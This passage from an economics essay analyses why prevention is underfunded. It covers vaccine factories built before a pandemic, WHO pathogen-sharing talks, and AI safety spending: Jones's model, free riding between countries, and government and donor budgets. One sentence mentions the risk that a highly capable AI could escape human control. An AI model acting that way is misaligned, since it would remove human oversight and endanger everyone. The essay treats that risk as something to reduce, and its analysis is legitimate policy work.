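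The two studies can both be right. The survey told people what each governor had done, and a referendum asks voters about the measure directly. In an ordinary election, few people know what the president spent on flood barriers, while relief makes the news. Politicians also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on state legislators, reports that they typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

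Better publicity might therefore help a good deal with floods and epidemics, but it is less clear that it would work for dangers nobody has experienced. Gilens and colleagues asked about weather and disease, and a voter who wants higher flood barriers may still reject a tax to reduce a disputed risk from AI.

### What one voter gains from studying a rare risk

Voters who decide on a tax for everybody cannot free ride on one another's money. They can still free ride on knowledge, because judging the package properly would take many hours of reading about viruses, missiles and AI, and each voter can hope that others will do it.

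On the cautious inputs, the package leaves the average American about 750 dollars better off after paying for it. If one well-informed vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding whether the government buys it, the expected benefit of becoming informed is less than a hundredth of a cent to the voter and nearly 25,000 dollars to all Americans together.

Learning about the risks is a public-good problem even within a single country, because everyone benefits from an electorate that understands them, whether or not they did any of the reading. As with the 10-dollar donation to the global defence, a little concern for others would be reason enough to spend an evening on it, if that were long enough to reach a sound judgement.

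In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), Shulman suggests that ordinary voters find it hard to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, or to tell an appropriate response from a self-serving one. If voters cannot tell when a government has handled the risk well, they cannot reward it for doing so.

Campaigning has the same problem as studying. Shulman and Thornley argue that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few would gain personally by working for one. A member of Congress who spends a year on a pandemic bill gives up a year of work on something voters will notice. Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care strongly about future generations will do this work unpaid, solving the problem for everyone else.

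### Success that nobody sees

Even an attentive public would struggle to judge whether prevention had worked. By the paper's estimates, a decade without the package has a more than 98 per cent chance of passing without a global catastrophe. A president would almost certainly see no catastrophe whether or not they funded the package, and if it did prevent one, probably nobody would know.

This difficulty also affects private purchases, so it is not a public-good problem. Someone who takes pills for high blood pressure never finds out whether the pills prevented a stroke, even though nobody else shares the benefit. The best remedy is information about how the risk has changed. A patient can get this by buying a blood pressure monitor, but a trustworthy estimate of the risk of nuclear war is a public good, which is useful to everybody and pays its producer almost nothing.

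Governments sometimes spend heavily on prevention when people can see it. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security, which passengers encounter every time they fly, and suggest that the United States may have spent too much on it after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A recent disaster can have the same effect for a while. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and the year after the storm, Californians voted for a 4.1-billion-dollar flood protection bond. But concern fades quickly, even among the victims. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent called flood and hurricane protection their top concern.

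## Vaccine factories built before a pandemic

A vaccine dose is a private good that companies sell at a profit every year, so a market might seem able to provide this kind of protection without help.

During Covid-19 the market was slow to supply vaccines. It took about two years from when the virus was detected to produce enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world's people, according to Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. Most of the delay came from scaling up production after regulators had approved the vaccines.

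Factories built before the outbreak would have shortened the wait for vaccines. Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that the output of such factories is still rivalrous, because a production line filling one country's order cannot fill another's at the same time. But everyone benefits from faster production, which means fewer infections, an economy that reopens sooner and a shorter queue for later buyers.

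### Why a manufacturer cannot collect the value

Covid-19 vaccines sold for 6 to 40 dollars per course (all the doses one person needs). Many people find profiting from a pandemic repugnant, so governments come under pressure to keep prices low.

A fixed price also gives companies no reward for speed. Suppose a government orders 100 million courses at 20 dollars each. A large factory could make them in one year, and a factory half the size would take two. The company receives 2 billion dollars either way, so it saves money by building the smaller factory. A contract could include fines for late delivery, but Glennerster, Che and colleagues note that fines anywhere near the social cost of the delay would bankrupt most firms.

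A government could promise today to pay $500 per course of vaccine in the next pandemic. Companies would have good reason to doubt the promise, because once the factories existed, the government then in power could demand a lower price and still get the vaccine.

The factory may also wait decades for a customer. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 per cent a year. If a company wants a yearly return of 10 per cent, a dollar of profit that arrives only in the next such pandemic is worth to it today, on average,

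0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09 dollars.

The company would therefore need to expect about 11 dollars of profit for every dollar spent on construction, not counting upkeep. Markets can work for rare events such as house fires, which insurers can cover because their customers pay every year, whether or not there is a fire. A vaccine maker has no such income unless somebody agrees to pay for standby capacity.

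Even a company free to set its own price would not be paid for all the value its vaccines create, because vaccination also slows the spread of disease and few customers would pay extra to protect other people. Slower spread is a public good in the strict sense, whereas low prices during a crisis result from the way governments buy vaccines.

### What another course was worth in 2021

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated how much the world gained from being able to make vaccines faster. They assumed the pandemic was costing 1 trillion dollars a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for the damage to health and education. They worked out how quickly different amounts of capacity would vaccinate 70 per cent of the world, and how much harm this would avoid over two years.

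| Yearly capacity, billions of courses | Global benefit, trillions of dollars | Added by the last billion courses | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 23 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 18 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 14 |

The world had capacity for roughly 3 billion courses a year, which gives an average benefit of 5,800 dollars per course, but the early courses provided most of the benefit. Capacity for a fourth billion was worth 1.4 trillion dollars if half of it was ready in January 2021 and the rest in April, 989 billion if all of it was ready in April, and 576 billion if all of it was ready in July. Even a year into the pandemic, an extra course of yearly capacity was therefore worth 576 to 989 dollars, at least 14 times the highest price that manufacturers received for a course.

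In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the same calculation to estimate that raising capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses was worth 1.75 trillion dollars to the world. At 15 dollars a dose, the added capacity brought manufacturers about 30 billion dollars in extra revenue, and less in profit.

These estimates of the benefits are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the harm ends once 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, and the real vaccines did not stop transmission well enough for that. But the extra capacity would still be worth the top price unless the estimate for the fourth billion were more than 14 times too high.

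Ahuja and colleagues also compared government purchases with their own model-based recommendations from August 2020. The recommended purchases would have let the United States finish vaccinating by March 2021 instead of July, and the world by October 2021 instead of June 2022. The time saved was worth $167 billion to the United States and $1.14 trillion to the world, well above the likely cost.

Free riding between countries does not explain why the United States passed up a gain of that size for its own people. Alex Tabarrok, who worked on both papers, gives a simpler reason in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). The team advised rich countries to invest a total of 100 billion dollars or more, and it met "sticker shock" everywhere. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), he estimates that governments spent perhaps 20 billion dollars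 on vaccines and trillions to support their economies.

### A programme for the next pandemic

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan calculated the value of building the factories in advance. They used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the ratio of large epidemics to small ones, and records from the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur now. They expect pandemics to cost the world an average of 712 billion dollars a year. Deaths, valued at 1.3 million dollars each, account for 519 billion of this, lost output for 112 billion, and lost schooling for 81 billion.

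The proposed programme would cost 60 billion dollars up front and 5 billion a year after that. In a pandemic, the world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if building began only after the outbreak. Between pandemics, the factories would be rented out to make ordinary vaccines. Compared with waiting, the programme would add 539 billion dollars in benefits and 35 billion in costs, a net gain of 504 billion.

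Unlike the estimates for asteroid defence and the American catastrophe budget, this one also shows how much additional spending would add to the gain. Spending 30 billion dollars up front would bring a net gain of 303 billion. Doubling the spending to 60 billion would add about 200 billion to that gain, and raising it to 113 billion would add another 200 billion. Returns fall as the programme grows, but 60 billion would still be too little, provided that costs did not rise steeply with the programme's size.

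Many of the inputs are uncertain. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, for example, so valuing every death at 1.3 million dollars may overstate the loss. But the programme would pay for itself even if deaths were valued at zero, because the lost output and schooling it would prevent are worth more than it costs. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting would be better only if pandemics were about 20 times rarer than they estimate.

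None of this depends on existential risk, because the main estimate leaves out any pandemic that would kill more than about 18 in every 1,000 people a year, a high estimate for the 1918 influenza. Including worse pandemics, up to human extinction, doubles the expected losses to about 1.5 trillion dollars a year and raises the programme's net gain to nearly 1.3 trillion. Nobody knows whether the pattern of past epidemics holds that far beyond the data. But a government that bought the factories for ordinary pandemics would get some protection against the worst ones at no extra cost, as long as people could still run the factories.

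### Who pays for an idle factory

With an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for doses if regulators approve the vaccine. Pfizer's Covid-19 contract worked this way, so Pfizer would have lost what it spent on production lines if the vaccine had failed. It still built capacity before approval, but not enough to serve the world in 2021. A company that relied on such a promise to build a factory before any outbreak would also lose money if no pandemic came.

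Leaving the risk with companies can be expensive for the buyer. Suppose two companies could each build a factory for 100 million dollars. One has a 50 per cent chance of producing a working vaccine and the other 10 per cent, but the government cannot tell which is which. The weaker company will build only if success pays at least 1 billion dollars, so the government has to offer that sum to both. On average it pays

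0.5 × 1 billion + 0.1 × 1 billion = 600 million dollars

for two factories that cost 200 million. Paying the construction bills directly would cost only the 200 million.

If governments reimbursed the full cost of a factory, even a company with a hopeless vaccine would build one. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay most of the building cost and link the rest of the reward to success and speed. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for buying Covid-19 vaccines, signed many contracts of roughly this kind. Taxpayers bore most of the risk that a factory would go unused, and the companies bore the rest.

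Between pandemics, a government can pay manufacturers a yearly fee to keep vaccine production capacity available. Germany signed such contracts with five companies in 2022. The government pays whether or not a pandemic comes. The companies can use the production lines for other vaccines, which also keeps their staff in practice. The fee does not guarantee that a factory will work when needed. Contamination kept the American company Emergent BioSolutions from delivering on its reserve contracts during Covid-19.

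Pooled funds spread the loss among their contributors if what they paid for is never needed. COVAX, an international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly, could sign contracts only with money it already held, and contributions took months to arrive. By the time it made most of its commitments, rich countries had signed their own deals. Two other pools operate between pandemics. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund supports preparedness, including surveillance for new pathogens, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) mainly pays for vaccine development.

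### Rich countries can buy for themselves

A country that pays for a factory can demand the first doses from it. This makes the factory partly excludable, more like a place in a bunker than an asteroid defence, and should make it easier to fund. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a programme covering only the United States would bring Americans a net gain of 61 billion dollars, or 183 dollars each. Brazil acting alone would gain 15 billion dollars, or 70 dollars per person. If costs rise in proportion to population, the American programme would need about 2.5 billion dollars up front.

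Events in 2020 partly support this argument. Rich countries invested billions in vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, mostly through their own contracts. Ahuja and colleagues found that a rich country does better by buying alone than by joining a scheme that distributes vaccines by population.

A country buying for itself will still build too little for the world. Factories able to vaccinate 70 per cent of Americans in six months could then supply other countries, but they would need about 12 years to vaccinate the same share of the world's population. Other countries would have to build too, and each would have some reason to wait, because a country that has already built factories competes less for scarce supplies in a pandemic, which lowers prices for countries that did nothing. But as in the volunteer's dilemma, a country gains by building if nobody else does.

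The purchase's effect on other buyers depends on the contract. Paying for new production lines shortens the wait for everyone, while reserving existing ones makes other buyers wait longer. Nine months after regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than 8 per cent of people in Africa had been vaccinated. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite research that attributes more than 60 per cent of the delay in poorer countries to signing purchase agreements later.

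Even a government that has paid for vaccines cannot be sure of receiving them if the factory is abroad. India and some European Union countries restricted vaccine exports when their own people were short of doses. Because governments fear such restrictions, they tend to favour domestic manufacturers, even when a foreign vaccine is more likely to work.

Rich countries did not keep all the vaccine factories they had in 2021, even though they could have reserved the doses for their own people. At their peak, the world's manufacturers were making 580 million doses a month of mRNA vaccine, the type easiest to adapt to a new virus. At that rate, covering 70 per cent of the world would have taken more than a year and a half, yet by 2022 companies were already closing some of the production lines. A country that loses its own capacity cannot count on foreign factories to serve its people first, so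 letting that capacity go looks less like free riding than like the fading public interest in prevention that also affects flood defences.

### The Pandemic Agreement and funding in late 2026

Poorer countries have sought a guaranteed share of vaccines in the next pandemic through WHO. According to WHO, its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. They missed the original May 2026 deadline. Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

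Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their output and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

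The two sides of the exchange are hard to balance because genetic data is close to a public good. Once a country publishes it, any company can use it, and the country has nothing left to bargain with. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that African governments have proposed letting states or regions keep control of the material until a manufacturer signs contracts on access and benefits.

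The 20 per cent rule would divide the vaccines that factories produce, but it wouldn't pay for building any factories. By itself, it would slightly weaken a company's reason to build, since each new production line would earn less. Governments could make up for this by paying for capacity directly.

The United States, which ran Operation Warp Speed, is outside these arrangements. It says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Other rich countries are also giving less. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that direct health aid from governments is shrinking sharply and that experts expect development banks to replace much of it. Where loans replace grants, the borrowing country has to repay the money even if it never needs what it bought.

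Some countries are still contributing. In September 2026 Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged 240 million dollars for CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI 2026). Norway promised 106 million and Britain up to 134 million, which is about 19 dollars per Norwegian and 2 dollars per Briton. Norway is giving more per person even though a small country has the most to gain from letting others pay. Over five years, the three pledges average 48 million dollars a year, about 1 per cent of the yearly upkeep of the programme that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose.

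Britain also supports a World Bank plan to let countries finance vaccines as soon as warning signs appear, according to Newsroom America's *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). This could fix COVAX's problem of waiting for cash, but the money would still arrive after an outbreak had begun, too late to build factories in advance.

Countries that buy only for themselves provide the least protection against regional threats, as an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports that the Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, had killed more than 3,500 people there by 13 September 2026, and that no licensed vaccine existed. Glennerster, Che and colleagues had warned that research on regional threats would be underfunded if it depended on the self-interest of rich countries. Britain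 is now spending 78 million pounds on the response to this epidemic, more than three quarters of the maximum it has promised CEPI for five years of work on all epidemics.

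## Spending on AI safety when several countries share the benefit

Economists can estimate the cost of future pandemics from four centuries of epidemics. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so a budget for AI safety, meaning work to stop AI from doing serious harm, has to start from a guess about the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes that the question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. Jones considers the risks that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus and that an AI far more capable than people could escape human control.

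A quick version of Jones's argument uses only the value of a statistical life. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to the average American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of output annually. But this is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore built a model that also accounts for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

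### One decision-maker, one risk

In the model, a single decision-maker represents all of society. For ten years, the decision-maker divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. Then humanity either dies out or survives and faces no further danger from AI. The decision-maker gives no weight to future generations.

| Input | Baseline | Range tried in simulations |
|---|---|---|
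| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | half | none to all |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's whole output removes | half | none to 99% |
| Value of a life today, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Spending one full year's output on safety would therefore cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. A second year's output would halve the remaining removable risk, bringing the total to 0.625 per cent, but no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5 per cent.

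The decision-maker should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If s is the share of output spent on safety, Jones's equation for that point, with the baseline numbers filled in, is

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The number 4.23 is what the first dollar's worth of safety is worth in dollars, according to the equation. It comes from multiplying five things together:

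6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.904 × 135 ≈ 4.23.

The 6.93 is the rate at which spending reduces risk. At that rate, spending one year's output, or a tenth of the decade's total, removes half of the risk that money can remove. The next two numbers are the share of the risk that money can remove and the risk itself. The 0.904 discounts the benefit by 1 per cent a year for ten years. The 135 is the value of a life at the end of the decade, when a person who is now 40 will have 30 years left to live, down from 40 years today.

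As s rises, the left side of the equation grows, because each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks, because giving up consumption hurts more as less of it remains. The two sides are equal when s is 0.158, so the decision-maker should spend 15.8 per cent of output on safety every year for ten years. That would remove two thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

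Jones then changed the inputs one at a time. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers the answer to 8.3 per cent of output. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the answer is 5.9 per cent. If the decision-maker also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the answer rises to 29.5 per cent.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was so low, or spending reduced it so little, that even the first dollar was not worth spending.

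### A decade of costs counted as one year

These shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. One year's output is about 85,000 dollars per American. Spending all of it would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only 25,000 dollars per person if a life is valued at 10 million dollars. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's output. Yet spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of one year's output and remove only two thirds of that risk.

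The equation measures spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of a life in single years of consumption, so safety looks ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline decision-maker should spend nothing. The average of 8.1 per cent comes from the same equation, so it is also too high.

The case for spending still holds if the risk is larger than the baseline assumes, or if spending reduces it more effectively.

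| Risk of extinction within ten years | Removable risk that a year's output removes | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | half | 0 |
| 5% | half | 8.3% |
| 10% | half | 15.8% |
| 1% | 99% | 2.1% |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. But the survey did not ask specifically about the next ten years. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent over a century, which Shulman and Thornley used for their catastrophe budget, comes to about 1 per cent per decade.

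### Several countries, each deciding alone

Jones does not say who would do the spending. Chevalier, whose comment on his paper includes the asteroid calculation discussed earlier, suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to its output. The world would then spend the right amount only if the governments agreed to act together. The calculation below, which neither Jones nor Chevalier made, extends Jones's equation to governments that decide separately.

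Suppose that the world consists of n identical countries, all facing the same risk. The risk depends on how much they spend in total, so a dollar does as much good in one country as in another. Each government cares only about its own people and chooses its budget without any agreement, taking the others' budgets as given. It pays the full cost of every dollar it spends, but its people get only one nth of the benefit. Each country's equation is therefore

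e^(6.93s) = (4.23/n) × (1 − s)².

| Countries | Benefit to the payer of its first dollar | Share of output each spends | Removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.23 | 15.8% | 67% |
| 2 | $2.12 | 8.3% | 44% |
| 3 | $1.41 | 3.8% | 23% |
| 4 | $1.06 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 5 or more | $0.85 or less | 0 | 0 |

The table uses Jones's equation as he wrote it, with a risk of 1 per cent. The same figures hold for a risk of 10 per cent with the units corrected, because the tenfold increase in risk offsets a tenfold increase in cost. With the units corrected, if the risk is 1 per cent and the other baseline inputs are right, even a single world government should spend nothing, so there is no free riding to explain.

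With two countries, each government ignores the half of the benefit that goes to the other, so it spends what Jones's single decision-maker would spend if a life were worth only 5 million dollars. With five, the first dollar spent produces 4.23 dollars of benefit across all the countries, but only 85 cents of that goes to the country that spends it. No government therefore spends anything, although by Samuelson's condition all five should be spending 15.8 per cent.

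This result is harsher than the volunteer's dilemma for asteroids, in which each country still gained from acting if nobody else did. A country that acts alone on AI safety loses money, so waiting is its best choice whatever the others do.

Real countries are far from identical, which helps because a large country can gain enough from safety spending to pay for some itself. In Jones's model the value of a life rises with consumption, so a country's share of the benefit equals its share of world output. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, and all the others are too small to gain from spending anything. The large country would spend 1.5 per cent of its own output, or about 0.4 per cent of world output, far below the 15.8 per cent that would be best for everyone. As with asteroid defence, one large country would pay while the others benefited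 for free.

The result depends even more on how expensive safety is. The table assumes that removing half of the removable risk takes a year of world output. If it took only a year of American output, the United States would face the same choice as Jones's single decision-maker. On the table's other assumptions, it would then spend the full 15.8 per cent of its own output even if every other country spent nothing. Free riding is therefore a serious obstacle if AI safety costs a large share of world output, but a much smaller one if a single country can afford it.

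### Chevalier's objections

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but she questions using ordinary spending on safety to predict, or to set, what countries will pay to prevent extinction.

Jones's main example is Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output in the pandemic as people and businesses cut back to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Since AI may be at least as dangerous, he suggests, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Chevalier replies that a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, whereas much of what people paid for in the pandemic protected the payer. People who stayed at home lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and governments that invested in vaccines could vaccinate their own citizens first. Safer cars and aeroplanes, which supply much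 of the evidence on the value of a statistical life, also protect the people who pay for them.

This objection is stronger against the prediction than against the recommendation. Saving an American life is worth as much to the US government whether or not the same spending also saves a life in Brazil. If the American lives saved are enough to justify the spending, the benefits to foreigners are no reason to refuse it. Those benefits matter when the American lives alone don't justify the cost, because then someone else has to pay part of it.

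Chevalier next objects to Jones's assumption that the loss of everyone is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. She points out that the public may not be willing to pay that much to avoid extinction, and that some philosophers doubt extinction would be bad at all. She cites America's low spending on asteroid defence as evidence, but also gives another explanation for it, that people find it hard to judge very small probabilities. If voters care less about extinction than about the deaths that make it up, a government that follows their wishes should spend less than Jones recommends. If they misjudge the odds, the government should inform them, which is difficult when experts disagree about the odds.

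Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war, described earlier, shows that people can also err in the other direction. Someone who agreed with him would pay more to prevent extinction than the combined value of the individual lives.

Chevalier worries more about other countries' reactions with AI than with asteroids. If the United States and other rich countries pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the rest can use the results without contributing. If the United States instead holds back its own AI development, other countries may respond by taking more risk. She thinks this is especially likely in poorer countries, which have more to gain from rapid growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI industries if they think other countries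 are not doing the same.

A country that free rides by using a published safety method without paying for it makes the world no more dangerous, and may make it safer. But a country that speeds up because another has slowed down cancels some of the protection that the slowdown provided. The table above accounts for free riding but not for this response, so it may overstate the benefit of restraint.

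### What can be said for Jones

Jones knows the model leaves out the politics. He writes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people and that, without intervention, the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. He suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to pay for safety research. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he also proposed international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons.

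Several of Jones's inputs are cautious. The baseline gives no weight to future people or to the longer, richer lives that AI might make possible. Its maximum risk of 2 per cent is well below what many AI researchers expect, and when Jones raised it to 10 per cent, average spending in the simulations rose to 20.7 per cent of output. The mismatched units inflate that figure too, but higher risks would also raise a corrected figure.

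Jones's more modest claims depend much less on the model. In conference slides dated August 2025, he wrote that it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of American output, or 100 billion dollars. By the value of a statistical life, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth 34 trillion dollars to the 340 million people of the United States. Spending 100 billion would therefore pay for itself if it removed about 1 part in 340 of that risk. Spending 1 per cent of output, or 310 billion dollars, would have to remove about 1 part in 110.

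It is unknown whether the money would achieve that much. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, 310 billion dollars would remove only about 1/290 of the risk. But the baseline describes what happens when a country spends trillions, and under it the first billion is hardly more useful than the hundredth. Actual spending is still in the first few billion dollars, which could do far more good than the baseline implies because research usually starts with the most promising projects.

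### What governments pay

The US government's main office for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The $10 million doesn't include research that other federal agencies pay for.

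Britain spends more on a similar office, the AI Security Institute. DSIT, the science ministry, gave it 66 million pounds for 2025–26 and planned to give it 60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another 120 million pounds, or about 161 million dollars, but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

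Even without the extra money, Britain's plan costs a little over a dollar per Briton each year, compared with 3 cents per American for CAISI. Free riding between countries would predict the opposite, since the United States has about five times as many people to protect and places a higher value on each life. Still, the benefit to Britons alone can justify Britain's spending. If a British life is worth 2 million pounds, 60 million pounds a year is worth spending as long as it reduces a 1 per cent risk by at least 1 part in 23,000.

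Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the President had kept up spending on asteroid defence while cutting spending on AI risk. CAISI's budget stayed level, so the cuts must have fallen elsewhere. Free riding cannot easily explain why one government would treat two global public goods so differently. Hiring also constrains CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that the people it needs can earn much more in private companies.

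Some beneficiaries of AI safety research already pool their money to fund it, though so far only on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that governments, companies and charities pay into. It had more than £27 million by February 2026, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and other supporters include the Australian government and a Canadian research institute. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

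### What donors pay

Private donors spend far more than these two offices. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed 168 million dollars to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass 1 billion in 2026. These figures are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money over several years. The largest grant, 160 million dollars, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

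The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the next largest donors but warns that some of its figures are guesses and some grants appear more than once.

| Funder | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Grants promised for AI safety, security and training people for the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025, about $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Gifts it directed, including other donors' money |
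| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | All its giving, including some for animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million in recent years | Mostly grants to reduce existential risk from AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year | The institute's planned budget, without the extra £120 million |
| US CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | One office's budget |

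The 2026 figures add up to roughly 1.4 billion dollars, if Longview's covers only the first half of the year. That is less than half of 1 per cent of the 310 billion that Jones considers a minimum, but it is still a large increase. *Future-proofing*, a 2025 *New York Times* column reprinted by DT Next, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over 100 million dollars on existential risk from AI in 2024. Coefficient Giving alone reports more than that for the same year, partly because it counts security and training as well as research aimed at existential risk.

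In the theory of free riding, individuals should be the last to pay for a global public good, yet they fund most of the visible spending on AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Concern for their own safety cannot explain gifts this large, since someone who valued their own life at 10 billion dollars would pay at most 100 million to escape a 1 per cent risk of death. They must care about other people. Such donors are rare, however. According to the funder bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have all been in the field for a long time, and the growing fame of AI has brought in little money from new donors.

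The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could change that. It has promised to invest at least 1 billion dollars over a year, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). But that money is for curing diseases, helping workers and other causes as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience. According to OpenAI, even AI resilience includes preparing for natural epidemics, along with testing AI models and research on making them safe. Adding the whole billion to the table would greatly overstate what the foundation spends on AI safety.

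### What companies pay

The largest gap in these figures is AI companies' own spending, because the companies do not appear to publish comparable totals. Much of their safety work also improves the product. Customers who pay for a chatbot want it to follow instructions, so a company has a private reason to pay for some alignment research. It has less reason to pay to prevent harm to people who never use its products. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which harm the person depicted. Almost everyone harmed by an extinction would likewise have no connection to the company.

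Dollars may also be the wrong measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Using chips for safety then means giving up what customers or other researchers could have done with them. In one version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. That is a much better return than Jones assumes, but both figures rest on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants companies to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

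Money raised by companies that promise safe AI does not make up the shortfall either. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says it will keep safety ahead of capability, but it intends to advance both, and its investors are buying a share of its future profits.

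Far more money goes into AI as a whole. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than 7 trillion dollars on expanding AI over five years, or about 1.4 trillion a year. The governments and donors in the table spend about a tenth of a cent on safety for each of those dollars. The comparison shows that the world could afford much more safety work, but not how much more would be worth funding.

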